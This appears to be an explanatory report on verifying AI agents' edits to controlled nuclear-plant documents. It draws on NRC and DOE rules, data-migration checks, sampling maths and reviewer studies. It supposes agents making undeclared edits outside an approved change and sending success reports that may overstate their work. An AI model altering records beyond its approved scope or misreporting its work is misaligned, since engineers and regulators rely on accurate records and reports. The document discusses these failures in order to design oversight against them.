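The NRC still inspects plant engineering under its *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025), a procedure that took effect in July 2025. A team visits each site every four years and spends about 420 hours examining a sample of equipment, modifications and the plant's decisions about which changes need NRC approval. The procedure sets a range of 7 to 12 samples per site, a very small share of a plant's equipment.

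That works out to about 105 hours a year per site. In 1997, engineering inspections averaged 613 hours per reactor. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the 1997 figure covers all engineering inspections and the recent one covers a single programme.

There seems to be no recent count of design-basis issues comparable to the one for 1997, so published figures can't show whether plants' records have improved. The NRC is also changing how much it inspects. In July 2025, it began inspecting only the minimum number of samples its procedures require. Its staff have also proposed cutting routine inspection procedures from 47 to 30 and making major changes to engineering inspections, subject to the commissioners' approval. The NRC says the wider revision is meant to make oversight more efficient. If plants report fewer design errors in the next few years, the decline could come from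 better records, fewer inspections or both.

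## How nuclear configuration management controls a change

A nuclear plant that lets an AI agent edit controlled documents must make the agent follow existing rules. The Department of Energy still lists its 2016 standard, *Configuration Management*, as current. The standard divides configuration management into design control, work control, change control, document control and assessments. Commercial power plants follow separate NRC rules that cover many of the same topics.

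### The five elements

Design control means recording what each important component must do and why, and keeping that record consistent with the plant as built. The Department of Energy recommends keeping this information in an equipment database that other parts of the organisation use as their primary source of design information. Staff fill the database with the best information available, so some entries may be less certain than they look.

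Two entries for the same component can differ for a good reason. In one of the department's examples, the design basis requires a pump to deliver 160 gallons a minute, but the design requirement specifies a pump rated at 200. The engineer may have wanted some margin, or 200 may have been a size that was on sale. An AI agent asked to remove inconsistencies could mistake the difference for an error and change 200 to 160.

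Work control covers jobs on the equipment, from planning to the final check. If workers find that a job requires a further change, they should stop until someone has analysed and approved that change. An agent that notices a misprint while editing something else could follow the same rule by reporting the misprint without correcting it.

Change control is the review of a proposed change before anyone makes it. Document control gets the approved version of a document to the people who need it and replaces the old one. Assessments check for mismatches between the requirements, documents and equipment, and for their causes. They include walkdowns, periodic equipment tests and checks on a sample of the design requirements.

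### The rules for commercial plants

The NRC's quality rules for commercial plants are the 18 criteria of Appendix B to its reactor licensing regulations. CustomsMobile's *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* reproduces them as amended in March 2026. Four of them matter most for document editing:

- Criterion III requires plants to translate the design basis correctly into drawings, procedures and instructions. Someone other than the original designer has to check the design.
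- Criterion VI requires authorised staff to review each changed document and approve it for release. The organisation that reviewed the original also reviews the change, unless the plant names another.
- Criterion XVI requires plants to correct problems promptly. For a significant problem, they must also find the cause and prevent a repeat.
- Criterion XVIII requires regular audits by people who have no direct responsibility for the work.

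Criterion XVI could be difficult to meet for a plant that uses an AI agent. If a model miscopies a setpoint and then copies it correctly on the next attempt, engineers may never learn why it failed. They could still prevent a repeat by changing the software around the model.

Nuclearn's agent screens plant changes under another NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.59. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a plant needs a licence amendment if a change affects its technical specifications, which are the operating limits in its licence. It also needs one if the change would:

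- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident happens, or in how likely important equipment is to malfunction
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident or malfunction
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the calculation methods in the safety analysis report.

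Plants can make other changes to the facility or procedures in that report on their own authority, but they must keep a written evaluation explaining why each change did not need an amendment, and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. They must keep records of equipment changes for as long as they hold the licence, but records of procedure changes for only five years. If someone questions a procedure change six years later, the explanation may be gone, as it was for PG&E's 390 psi pressure limit.

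Federal Register (1998) describes the rule's earlier test, which was whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question". The Department of Energy still uses that test, and its wording is stricter. A change raises such a question if it could increase the probability of an accident at all or reduce a margin of safety.

The NRC may soon loosen its rules. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes to let plants use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. Plants could also change their calculation methods without prior review if they had an acceptable programme for checking their computer models. A new Appendix T would offer some applicants a streamlined alternative to Appendix B.

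In July, Patel (2026) reported on the 553-page proposal in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. It was apparently still pending in late October, when Hale (2026) described a different rule, in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, as the first major reactor rule the NRC had finalised under the same presidential order. If the NRC adopts the proposal, more changes will depend on a plant's own analyses, and so on the records behind them.

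The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also publishes guidance on configuration management, and the Department of Energy refers readers to it for help recovering a lost design basis. One method is the "smart search", in which staff go straight to the documents most likely to contain the missing information.

### Rules built on experience

The Department of Energy says its standard draws on industry practice and experience at its own facilities. The standard reports no trial comparing facilities that used these methods with facilities that didn't, so it doesn't show how many errors each step catches. Its advice still deserves some weight, because people who have dealt with bad records probably know a good deal about how records go wrong.

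Appendix B dates from 1970, so plants had worked under it for decades when inspectors found the incorrect records in the 1990s. A plant can therefore be subject to the rules and still have many errors. These errors don't show that the rules are useless, since the records might have been worse without them and some of the oldest plants were designed before the rules existed.

The department's standard contains a few broken references. One passage cites Appendix G for an example change request and Appendix H for an example change package, but these are in Appendices I and J. The sample walkdown procedure lists an Attachment I-1 that is really K-1. All three are two letters out, which suggests that someone added two appendices and did not update every reference to the appendices after them. The mistakes are harmless, since a reader can see that Appendix G is about something else, but the department's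 formal process for agreeing technical standards did not catch them.

### One setpoint change from request to walkdown

In the department's example of a routine change, a pump's starting setpoint goes from 60 to 62.5 psig. The equipment database gives the acceptable range as 55 to 65 psig. Suppose this is a standby pump and an AI agent proposes the change after reading test reports in which the pump started late.

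**Request.** The agent drafts a change request with a unique number, a description of the change, the reason for it, the equipment affected and the alternatives the agent considered. The department's example form also asks for the names of a sponsor, a design engineer and the design authority, who is responsible for the component's requirements. The agent can fill in the form, but the sponsor would presumably have to be an employee.

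**Affected documents.** Someone lists every document that gives the old setpoint or depends on it, such as the drawing, the test procedure and the training material. An AI search tool could help find these documents. For each one, the example form records the new revision number, the affected pages or sections, and whether staff need the updated version before they can run the equipment.

**Technical review.** People from every affected discipline consider what else the change might disturb. The department gives the example of a hidden effect from removing a door for maintenance, which could weaken fire protection or security. For the pump, 62.5 psig is within the recorded range, so the change generally needs no new design analysis. The reviewers must still check nearby equipment. If an alarm warns operators at 63 psig, before the pump starts, they would now have very little time to respond.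 A commercial plant would also screen the change under 10 CFR 50.59.

**Independent verification.** Someone who did not prepare the change checks its inputs, assumptions and planned tests. This change involves no new calculation, so the verifier mainly confirms that the range of 55 to 65 is current and applies to this pump.

**Approval.** Managers consider whether the change is necessary and worth its cost. The person with authority for this type of change then signs it.

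**Revision and release.** A technician resets the pressure switch and tests it. The agent edits the documents, and each one gets a new revision number and date. Critical documents, such as operating procedures, should be ready before the pump goes back into service, and the others can follow.

Months or years later, two people may do a walkdown, in which they compare the installed switch with the drawing. The department's sample list of what to record for an instrument includes its manufacturer, model and pressure rating, but not its setpoint, which staff would normally check in a periodic test.

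Because of the order of these steps, reviewers may approve a description of the change before the AI agent produces the final files, so a silent error can enter after the most careful review is over. Even if the change package includes marked-up drafts, the agent could make a mistake when it turns a draft into the final version. Appendix B's requirement to review a changed document before release could catch the mistake if the reviewer reads the finished file and doesn't rely on the earlier approval.

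### A corrupted range

Suppose an agent, while updating the name of the switch's manufacturer, accidentally changes the recorded range from 55–65 to 45–65 psig. The change to 62.5 goes ahead as before, because 62.5 lies within both ranges. A year later, an engineer wants the pump to start less often and proposes a setpoint of 50.

| Step | What people check | Would they notice the wrong range? |
|---|---|---|
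| Request | 50 lies within the recorded range | No |
| Technical review | Effects on other equipment and disciplines | Perhaps, if the system's engineer remembers the real limit |
| Independent verification | The inputs to the change | Yes, if the verifier opens the original setpoint calculation |
| Test after the change | The switch trips at 50 psig | No |
| Revision and release | Every document gives 50 | No |
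| Walkdown | The switch matches the drawing | No |
| Periodic design assessment | A sample of design requirements | Yes, if the sample includes this range and someone traces it to the calculation |

A different test after the change might reveal that the standby pump started too late, if technicians stopped the running pump and measured how far the pressure fell. But a test written only to confirm the new setpoint would pass.

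The main defence is therefore a verifier who checks the number against the calculation. But the database exists so that people don't have to look up the calculation every time, which gives the verifier a reason to skip this step. If the verifier also relies on the database, the check will not catch a wrong number there.

An error that widens a range also removes a check that could catch it. If the agent had instead narrowed the range to 55–61, the change to 62.5 would have fallen outside it and required a new analysis, which would probably have exposed the mistake.

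Periodic sampling could take a long time to find the error. If a plant traces a random 5% of its database entries to their sources every two years, the chance of checking this one at least once in ten years is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

A comparison of the database before and after the agent's edit would reveal the change from 55 to 45 the same day.

### Approved changes waiting to enter a document

Each revision of a drawing takes work, and the Department of Energy suggests incorporating small changes in batches. It lets each facility set a limit on how many changes can wait before someone has to revise the document. The limit can depend on the type of document, its priority, how complex the changes are and how much they overlap.

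A long backlog is confusing because the changes can overlap. For example, a drawing might show the pump's setpoint as 60 psig and have three approved changes waiting. The first raises the setpoint to 62.5, the second replaces the pressure switch, and the third lowers the setpoint to 61 to suit the new switch. The correct setpoint is 61, but a reader can get a wrong number from an approved document. Someone who looks only at the drawing will think the setpoint is 60, and someone who finds the first notice but misses the third will think it is 62.5.

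AI agents work fast enough to shorten this backlog, so plants would have less reason to wait for a batch. Revising a document for one change at a time would also make accidental edits easier to spot, because every difference between two versions should belong to the same approved change. When an agent incorporates ten changes at once, a reviewer has to match each difference to one of the ten.

### Changes that nobody declares

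The process starts when someone declares a change. If an agent alters a setpoint while correcting a manufacturer's name, the change request covers only the name, and nobody assembles a technical team to review the setpoint. The Department of Energy counts any alteration to a facility's documentation as a change, so the accidental edit should go through change control, but nobody can submit a change they don't know about. Screening under 10 CFR 50.59 also misses undeclared changes.

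The department tells its contractors to identify every way a change can start, and warns that "change mechanisms that are not identified cannot be controlled." A plant could follow this advice by listing AI agents as a change mechanism and sending all their edits through change control. That would prevent an agent from editing a file outside the process, but it wouldn't reveal an extra edit inside a file the agent had permission to open.

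People make undeclared changes too, for example by typing in the wrong spreadsheet cell. But someone who corrects one line of a procedure normally leaves the rest alone, so reviewers have had good reason to concentrate on the pages listed in the request. They have much less reason to do so when a model has regenerated the whole file.

Under the department's sample walkdown procedure, staff may copy the information from a radioactively contaminated data sheet onto a clean one and destroy the original, but only after two people have verified and signed the copy. This check guards against accidental copying errors. A plant could apply the same rule to any file that a model rewrites.

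### Can a second copy of the model verify the first?

A second instance of the same model probably can't serve as the independent verifier under current rules, though it would be fast and cheap. Appendix B calls for "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", who may work for the same organisation. The Department of Energy defines independent design verification as the work of a different person, who often uses a different calculation method. Neither text mentions AI. On a plain reading, a model is not a person or an individual, so a human has to take responsibility for the verification, whatever software they use.

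Regulators could change the wording, so it also matters whether a second instance could adequately check the first one's work. A second instance in a fresh session works without access to the first one's reasoning and may well catch a random slip, such as a miscopied digit. But both instances have the same training, so if a table is easy to misread, they may misread it in the same way.

Suppose an agent gets 20 of 1,000 edits wrong. A checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, and who misses one error in ten, would leave two wrong edits. If the checker is instead a second instance of the agent, and 12 of the 20 errors come from a misunderstanding that both instances share, it will miss all 12 and about one of the other eight, leaving about 13. There seems to be no published measurement of how many errors two instances share when they work on engineering records, so a plant can't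 tell which result is closer to the truth.

The second instance would also need to open the edited file, the baseline and the source calculation itself, because reading only the first instance's summary of its edit would not be independent verification. The department's walkdown procedure covers a similar case, in which a valve's nameplate can be read only from a ladder. Both members of the team have to climb up and read it. One person calling the details down to the other does not count as independent verification, because the person on the ground hasn't seen the nameplate.

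Ordinary software may be better for checking a language model's edits than another copy of the model. A program that extracts every number from two versions of a file and lists the differences has its own faults, but it won't misinterpret a sentence as a model might. The human verifier could use the list to decide which source documents to open. Appendix B already provides for checking by a different method, since it names alternative calculations and tests among the ways to verify a design.

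### Can reviewers keep up?

An agent can propose changes much faster than people can review them. The department's example form has space for ten kinds of reviewer, including operations, maintenance, security, radiation protection and training, though most changes won't need all ten. An agent might draft 100 change requests in a day. If five people each spend half an hour on every request, the reviews will take 250 hours, which is more than a week of full-time work for six people.

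The plant could limit how many changes the agent may propose. This would protect the reviewers' time but give up much of the speed that made the agent attractive.

Another answer is graded review, which the department already allows. Facilities can give the most attention to the equipment whose failure would do the most harm and let more junior staff approve less important changes. Grading changes the depth of a review but doesn't permit anyone to skip a requirement. The department cautions that using many grades is not always cheaper than using two or three, or a single process for everything.

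Graded review works less well when an edit can have accidental effects. Correcting a supplier's address looks like the lowest grade of change, but the same file may also contain setpoints. If the agent could have altered any of them, the grade should depend on the most important value in the file. Almost every edit would then need a full review, so grading would save little work.

The change package already lists the pages or sections that a change affects, so software can solve much of this problem by comparing every edited file with its baseline and rejecting any difference outside that list. An edit contract, a machine-readable statement of what one edit may change, is based on this idea. Once the software has shown that only the address is different, a light review of it is reasonable.

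The list has to be more precise than a human editor usually needs. If the package lists only page 3 as affected, the software will accept an accidental change to any other number on that page. The package should include the exact entry with its old and new values, such as "starting setpoint, 60 psig to 62.5 psig." The software could then also catch an agent that edits the right entry but types 65.2.

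## Verification methods from large data migrations

Banks, hospitals and drug makers sometimes move millions of records from an old computer system to a new one. Such a data migration resembles an AI agent rewriting a document in that software reproduces everything, users expect the content to stay the same, and nobody can read all of the result. The people who run migrations have developed ways to check them, most of which are ordinary database work that doesn't need AI.

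A hypothetical example shows what the checks can find. A plant moves its equipment database to new software. The database has 40,000 fields, ten for each of 4,000 components. One component is the pressure switch that starts the standby pump, with a setpoint of 6.2 bar gauge. The new software stores pressures in kilopascals, so the setpoint should become 620.

### Preparing the data

Before a migration, staff profile the source data by running a program that counts blank fields, duplicates and formats, and finds the highest and lowest values. In the setpoint field, it might find 40 numbers with a comma as the decimal point and 12 entries that read "see note 4". Conversion software might reject "6,2" or read it as 62. Profiling finds these problems in minutes, but it misses a wrong value that looks normal, such as a setpoint that someone mistyped as 5.2.

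Running the same profile after the move can expose an error that isn't visible in any single record. In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example from drug manufacturing. A company's AI tool rated the risk of incidents at its sites, and quality staff approved each rating because it looked reasonable. When they compared several months of ratings, they saw that one site never received a high rating. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it underrated incidents at this one, which did packaging. The staff found the error by the same kind of comparison across many records, although they weren't migrating data.

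Staff also write mapping rules, which state where each old field goes and how to convert it. Writing the rules forces people to settle what each field means, which can be difficult. *Development and validation of the SickKids Enterprise-wide Data in Azure Repository (SEDAR)* describes how a children's hospital copied its patient records into a database for reports and research. The time at which someone ordered a laboratory test could come from several tables and columns. A rule that picks the wrong column will accurately copy a real time, but not the time the test was ordered. Hospitals also use different names for the same condition, and *Toward Safer Diagnoses* gives anaemia as an example.

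A wrong rule does more damage than a single miscopied value because the software applies it to every record. Suppose the new pressure field holds absolute pressure, but the rule's author thought it held gauge pressure. The pump's setpoint should become about 721 kilopascals, but the rule produces 620, which as an absolute pressure is only about 5.2 bar gauge. A checking program that uses the same rule will also compute 620 and report no error. To find the mistake, someone who didn't write the rules has to look up a few components in both systems and work out the conversions independently.

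### Comparing the old and new data

After the move, the quickest check is a record count, which compares the number of components in each system. A control total adds up one field, such as the setpoint, across all the records in each system and compares the two sums after allowing for the change of unit.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file or a record. The chance that two different files will accidentally share a code is negligible, even if they differ by only one character. In field-by-field reconciliation, software applies the mapping rules to every old value, compares the result with the new value and lists each difference for someone to explain.

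The table shows which errors each check would find in the plant's database, assuming the program puts both copies of a record into the same format before hashing them.

| Error | Record count | Total of setpoints | Hash of each record | Field-by-field reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The switch's record is missing | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| The switch's record is missing, and another with the same setpoint appears twice | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
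| The switch's setpoint falls by 1 bar | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| One setpoint falls by 1 bar and another rises by 1 bar | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| "Gauge" becomes "absolute" in a unit field | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| A mapping rule is wrong | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The old database was already wrong | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A control total does not detect two errors that cancel each other out. Separate totals for each building make this less likely, because both errors would have to be in the same building. Totals also cover only numbers, so they do not detect changes to a written condition such as "one cooler in service".

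A hash detects any change but can't indicate whether someone intended it. It is ideal for a file that should not have changed at all, such as an archived drawing. It is less convenient for a migration that converts units, because every converted record will have a new hash. Putting both copies into the same format before hashing solves this, but the choice of format can hide errors. If the program removes all spaces to avoid false alarms, "pumps 1 2" and "pumps 12" will have the same hash.

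Reconciliation finds everything that the other three checks find, and it also shows the old and new values. The simpler checks are still worth running, partly because the reconciliation program can have faults. For example, if it only looks up each new record in the old database, it will miss any record that failed to arrive, but a count will detect the shortfall.

Comparing a migrated database with its source cannot correct errors that were already in the source. PG&E's pipeline database listed the pipe at San Bruno as seamless, when it actually had a welded seam. If PG&E had moved that database to new software, the old and new records could have matched perfectly and both been wrong.

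### How many records to sample

When the old records are on paper, a person has to compare them with the new ones and usually can't check them all. The person can check a random sample, but has to decide how large it should be so that finding no errors in it is good evidence that the full set has few.

Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is wrong. A record picked at random is right with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* records in a sample are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To conclude with confidence *C* that the error rate is below *p*, the checker needs a sample so large that a clean result would be unlikely if the rate were *p* or higher:

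(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and solving for the smallest sample gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole number. For 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the records are wrong, *n* is 59. For fewer than 1% it is 299, and for fewer than 0.1% it is 2,995. At 95% confidence, a good approximation is 3 divided by *p*.

A sample of 59 is conveniently small, but it supports only a weak conclusion. In a database of 40,000 fields, an error rate just under 5% means almost 2,000 wrong fields. The formula also holds only if the checker recognises every error in the sample. If the checker notices only three in four, the sample has to grow from 59 to 79.

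Now suppose that eight of the plant's 40,000 fields are wrong after the move, and an engineer checks 500 at random. Each wrong field has a 500 in 40,000 chance of being in the sample, or 1.25%. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the eight is

1 − (1 − 0.0125)⁸ ≈ 10%.

Suppose eight of the 40,000 fields in a database are wrong, and an engineer checks a random sample of 500. About nine times out of ten, the engineer will find no errors. The engineer can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of the fields are wrong, which is true but still allows for about 240 errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the eight errors, the engineer would need to check about 12,500 fields, and to have the same chance of finding all eight, more than 99% of the database.

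Automatic reconciliation compares all 40,000 fields and finds all eight errors, provided that the errors arose during the move and the mapping rules are right. It also flags harmless differences. If there are 300 of these, staff must explain 308 differences, which is still fewer than the 500 fields in the sample. Many of the harmless differences probably share a cause, such as a trailing space, so staff can resolve them together.

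Sampling is still the practical way to check whether the database matches the equipment, since software can't read a nameplate in the pump room. But engineers can sample some types of field more heavily than others. If 400 of the 40,000 fields are setpoints, an engineer could check all 400 against the original calculations, which is less work than checking 500 random fields.

### Error rates in migrated health records

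Published error rates for migrations are scarce. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a systematic review, found eight papers on moving data between health-record systems. One of those papers reported that the field had "very little empiric information" and that no two sites had used the same method.

*Data migration, validation and implementation of a new laboratory information system (LIS)* (Benitez, An and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Toronto hospital network moved ten years of pathology results into a new record system, Epic, and everything since 1988 into a separate archive. The team compared 221 reports with the originals, and 214 (96.8%) matched. If the 221 were a random sample, the true share of mismatches was probably between about 1% and 6%.

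The reported causes of the seven mismatches were missing records and wrongly combined ones, not altered results. Some patients had different addresses on file at two hospitals, which caused errors when the software merged their charts. Some results did not transfer because the old system had not properly linked them to a hospital visit.

Other missing results belonged to patients whose samples had come from elsewhere. These patients had no local patient number, and their results existed only in the laboratory's system. The results in Epic came from the hospitals' general record systems, so a count comparing Epic with those systems could have matched even though these results were missing. A count starting from the laboratory's complete list would have shown that they were missing.

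The hospital's first test cases concentrated on very common tests, such as electrolyte panels, and missed pathology. Benitez and colleagues also found that the initial migration had left out all autopsy and supplemental reports. Even a random sample could miss a gap like this. If one report in 1,000 is an autopsy, a sample of 59 has only about a 6% chance of including one. The usual remedy is to sample each type of record separately. For a plant, that would mean separate samples of setpoints, drawings and test procedures, because software may handle one type well and another badly.

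The Toronto team also found missing spaces between words and some gynaecological cytology reports filed under blood tests. It judged these faults non-critical and put off examining whether the wrong categories would affect searches. That may be reasonable when a doctor opens the report directly, but someone who filters by category could miss it.

Some health projects accept many more errors than a plant could. In the CERTAIN project, which collected hospital data for research and quality improvement, staff compared the loaded data with the hospital's records for up to 50 patients per data feed. *Automating Electronic Clinical Data Capture for Quality Improvement and Research* reports that they corrected the software and checked again until at least 95% of the data displayed accurately. An operator who relies on one setpoint can't tolerate the few per cent of random errors that researchers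 looking for trends often can.

Checking the same patients' records after each correction inflates the final score, because staff have already fixed the problems those records revealed. A fresh sample would give a fairer estimate. The same applies when a plant adjusts an AI agent's instructions until the agent passes a fixed set of test edits.

The children's hospital more sensibly checked accuracy on random samples, such as 100 laboratory tests, and completeness on all the activities. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 is evidence of an error rate below 3%. Checking all the activities for completeness can reveal missing records that staff could easily overlook in a small sample.

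### Trial runs, parallel running and rollback

In a trial run, staff migrate a copy of the data, reconcile it, correct the software, delete the result and start again. This finds faults that appear only with real data at full volume. It will miss faults caused by differences between the trial and the real move.

Parallel running means using the old and new systems side by side for a time and comparing their output. PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, called for it in an archived version of its guidance for cases where a computer replaced a manual system. Parallel running can reveal that the new software handles correct data wrongly, for instance by leaving a component off a maintenance list. But it doubles the work while it lasts, and a yearly task may not come up during that time.

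Rolling back to the old system limits the harm from errors but does not detect them. It becomes harder once people have entered data into the new system, because going back would discard that data.

Reconciliation isn't enough, as the British bank TSB found in 2018. Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, moved most of its services and customer data from Lloyds Banking Group's computers to a new platform developed by its Spanish owner, Sabadell. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), the data migrated successfully. But online, mobile and telephone banking failed almost immediately, the problems affected all 550 branches, and some faults lasted for months. The direct causes were mostly problems with the new systems' configuration, capacity and coding.

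TSB had planned to test performance with its two data centres running together, as they would in normal service. In the weeks before the migration, it accepted a supplier's proposal to test only one. The bank's IT staff did not see this as a risk, so they neither escalated nor recorded the decision. After the migration, errors in how the two centres worked together broke customers' online sessions. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that TSB had lost a chance to find some of these errors.

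The bank also relied on a letter in which the supplier said it was confident the platform was ready. The regulator found that the letter and the assurances behind it partly described intentions rather than completed work. An AI agent's message that it has edited a file successfully deserves similar caution.

TSB largely could not return to its old platform once the data had moved. Computer Weekly quotes IBM describing a comparable project in which the team ran several trial migrations, rolled them back and fixed the problems before launch. That bank then opened the new platform to project members, staff and selected customers in turn. IBM sells this kind of work, but opening the platform in stages would have limited how many people each fault affected at TSB. TSB's two regulators fined it a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

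For an engineering document, the equivalent failure would be a correctly edited procedure that won't open on the control room's computers, or whose links no longer work. Comparing the text with the baseline wouldn't show this, so someone would have to open the new file in the software that operators use.

Rolling back a document is easier than rolling back a bank's data migration, since the plant can keep the old revision and reissue it. But reissuing it doesn't undo work already done from the new revision. If a technician has already reset the pump's pressure switch to a wrong value, someone has to correct the switch as well.

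### Rules on migrating regulated records

The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), which covers computer systems in drug manufacturing, calls for checks that data "are not altered in value and/or meaning" during migration to another format or system.

Data can lose their meaning even when their values stay the same. The *GxP data integrity guide* from the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, gives the example of a record that reads only "3.5". The number is meaningless without the details that J Smith recorded 3.5 mg of sodium chloride from batch 1234 on 1 July 2014. Similarly, a migration could copy the standby pump's "6.2" correctly but omit the heading "bar gauge". The MHRA warns that organisations often underestimate how hard it is to preserve a record's full meaning.

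A spreadsheet can also lose its ability to recalculate. Guidance from PIC/S (2021) allows a company to move old records to a format that drops such functions when necessary, provided it assesses the risk first. The guidance also calls for documented migration procedures and a check that all the data arrived. If conversion isn't possible, the company should keep the old software so the records stay readable.

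Europe is revising Annex 11, with a target date in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*. The migration clause in the draft, published as PIC/S's *Annex 11*, calls for a validated process that takes into account the limits of both the sending and the receiving system. For example, a new field that holds only 40 characters would cut off a longer note. The clause unfortunately omits the 2011 wording about value and meaning, which describes what a checker should look for.

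Annex 22, a companion draft on AI, states that companies should not use language models in critical drug-manufacturing applications, including those that directly affect data integrity. Pharmaceutical Online reports that it was still a draft in early November 2026. If the final version keeps that wording, it would probably bar drug makers from letting a language model migrate or edit critical records, but it wouldn't apply to nuclear plants.

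The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Generic Letter 88-18* (1988) deals with nuclear plants that store records on optical disks. If a plant replaces its disk system with an incompatible one, it should convert the records and verify the copies before taking the old system out of service. It should also inspect random images periodically to check that their quality hasn't declined.

The NRC's *RIS 00-018* (2000) extends this to other electronic media. It accepts four industry guides, used together, as one way to keep electronic quality records. The guides cover authentication, protection against alteration, disaster recovery and software control. Following them is voluntary, but the underlying regulation requires electronic storage to be able to produce "legible, accurate, and complete records" for as long as the plant must keep them.

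Both nuclear documents were written for systems that store or copy records, and neither addresses software that rewrites them. The 1988 advice still works well for AI editing, since a plant can keep the old revision in force until someone has verified the new one. Neither the 2011 Annex 11 nor the NRC's 2000 guidance specifies a sample size or an acceptable error rate, so each company must choose and justify its own.

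### Where an edit differs from a migration

In a migration, the mapping rules determine what every field should contain afterwards. If *x* is the old value of a field, *y* is the new one and *m* is the rule for that field, then

*y* = *m*(*x*)

should hold for all 40,000 fields. An edit has a rule like this only for the fields it should leave alone, where *y* = *x*. For a field that the edit is supposed to change, *y* = *x* would mean that the agent hadn't done its job, and the old value may reveal nothing about the right new one.

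An edit contract separates the fields that the approved change names from all the others. Someone has to set the list of named fields before the agent starts, because a list that software built afterwards from the differences in the agent's file would include every accidental change.

The fields that should stay the same then need full reconciliation, with no sampling and no tolerance for unexplained differences. For the fields that should change, the right check depends on how precisely the request specifies the new value. Suppose a procedure has 200 fields, and an approved change raises the setpoint from 6.2 to 6.5 bar gauge, updates the switch's model number and adds a reason for the change to an empty notes field. Software can confirm that 197 fields are unchanged and that two contain the requested values. An engineer only has to judge the reason against the request.

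Sometimes the request gives a method instead of a value, such as "recalculate the setpoint for the new switch". Ordinary software can then repeat the calculation from the approved inputs and compare its result with the agent's. This is a stronger check than judging whether the new number looks plausible, although wrong inputs would make both results wrong.

Dividing the fields doesn't help if the request is incomplete, for instance if it omits the test procedure. A migration avoids this problem because it covers every field. For an edit, engineers have to find the dependent fields before anyone finalizes the list of fields.

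Software also has to match each field with its earlier version. This is easy in a migration because components in a database have permanent numbers. But when a new step 5 is inserted in a procedure, the old steps 5 to 12 become steps 6 to 13, and a program that matches steps by number will report changes in all of them. Giving each step a hidden, permanent identifier solves the problem, as long as the agent can't alter the identifiers.

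Trial runs are also less useful for AI edits. Conventional migration software normally produces the same output from the same data, so a clean trial is good evidence that the real migration will work. A language model may produce a different file on each attempt, so the plant has to check the exact file it will release.

A hash can ensure that the released file is the one the reviewer approved. After the reviewer approves the finished file, software records its hash, and the document system blocks the release of any file with a different hash. This would prevent the release of unreviewed changes when an agent produces the final version after reviewers have approved a draft.

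### Turning prose into fields

Reconciliation works on fields, but a safety case is mostly prose. Much of that prose does not need to be converted into fields. If the agent has submitted a small patch, most paragraphs should match the baseline exactly, and comparing each paragraph's hash with the baseline's can confirm this. Only the paragraphs that differ need closer examination.

Suppose the baseline reads "With one cooler in service, the standby pump starts at 6.2 bar gauge", and the edited version reads "The standby pump starts automatically at 6.2 bar gauge." A program that extracts only numerals finds 6.2 in both and reports no difference. Splitting each sentence into fields before comparing them makes the missing condition obvious.

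| Field | Baseline | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Standby pump | Standby pump |
| Action | Starts | Starts automatically |
| Value | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Unit | Bar gauge | Bar gauge |
| Condition | One cooler in service | None |

Simple rules can extract most numerals, units, component numbers and cross-references. Conditions are much harder to extract because writers can express them in many ways, such as "unless", "only if" or "except during refuelling". A language model can probably recognise more of them than fixed rules can, but it also makes mistakes. If it misses a condition in the baseline and the edit removes that condition, both versions will show "none" and the comparison will pass, much as two errors can cancel in a control total.

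A plant can test its extraction software by deliberately damaging copies of approved documents and counting how many of the changes the software finds. If the software finds all of 59 randomly chosen changes, the sampling formula gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of changes of that kind. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to find all of 299. The result covers only the kinds of damage in the test, so finding 299 altered numbers doesn't show that the software would find dropped conditions.

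It may be better to store important values, such as the setpoint, once in a database and have each document take them from there. An agent would then change one field, and software would update the text. The plant could test the conversion by turning the text back into fields, much like the round trips in DELEGATE-52. Computer scientists have formal laws for such two-way updates. But a mistake in a shared value would reach every document at once, so the check on that field has to be very good. A database also can't hold the reasoning in a safety case, so someone still has to read any part of the argument that an agent has changed.

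## Experiments on human and AI reviewers

To measure how well an engineer catches errors in an AI agent's changes to a safety case, researchers can plant known errors in a document and count how many the engineer finds. No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind on a nuclear plant's records, so the human detection rates here come from other kinds of work.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko asked students to search a spreadsheet for planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors on average, and in groups of three they found 83%. If three students had each found 63% independently, together they would have found

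1 − 0.37³ ≈ 95%.

The gap suggests that some errors were hard for everyone, although a group can also talk itself out of a correct finding.

Reviewers of prose may do much worse. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues sent medical papers with nine major planted errors to reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found about three on average. An engineer told to check every number would probably do better, since a journal reviewer may stop after finding one fatal flaw.

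### How AI advice affects reviewers

People tend to check less when a machine has already given an answer. This automation bias can lead them to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the tool didn't flag it.

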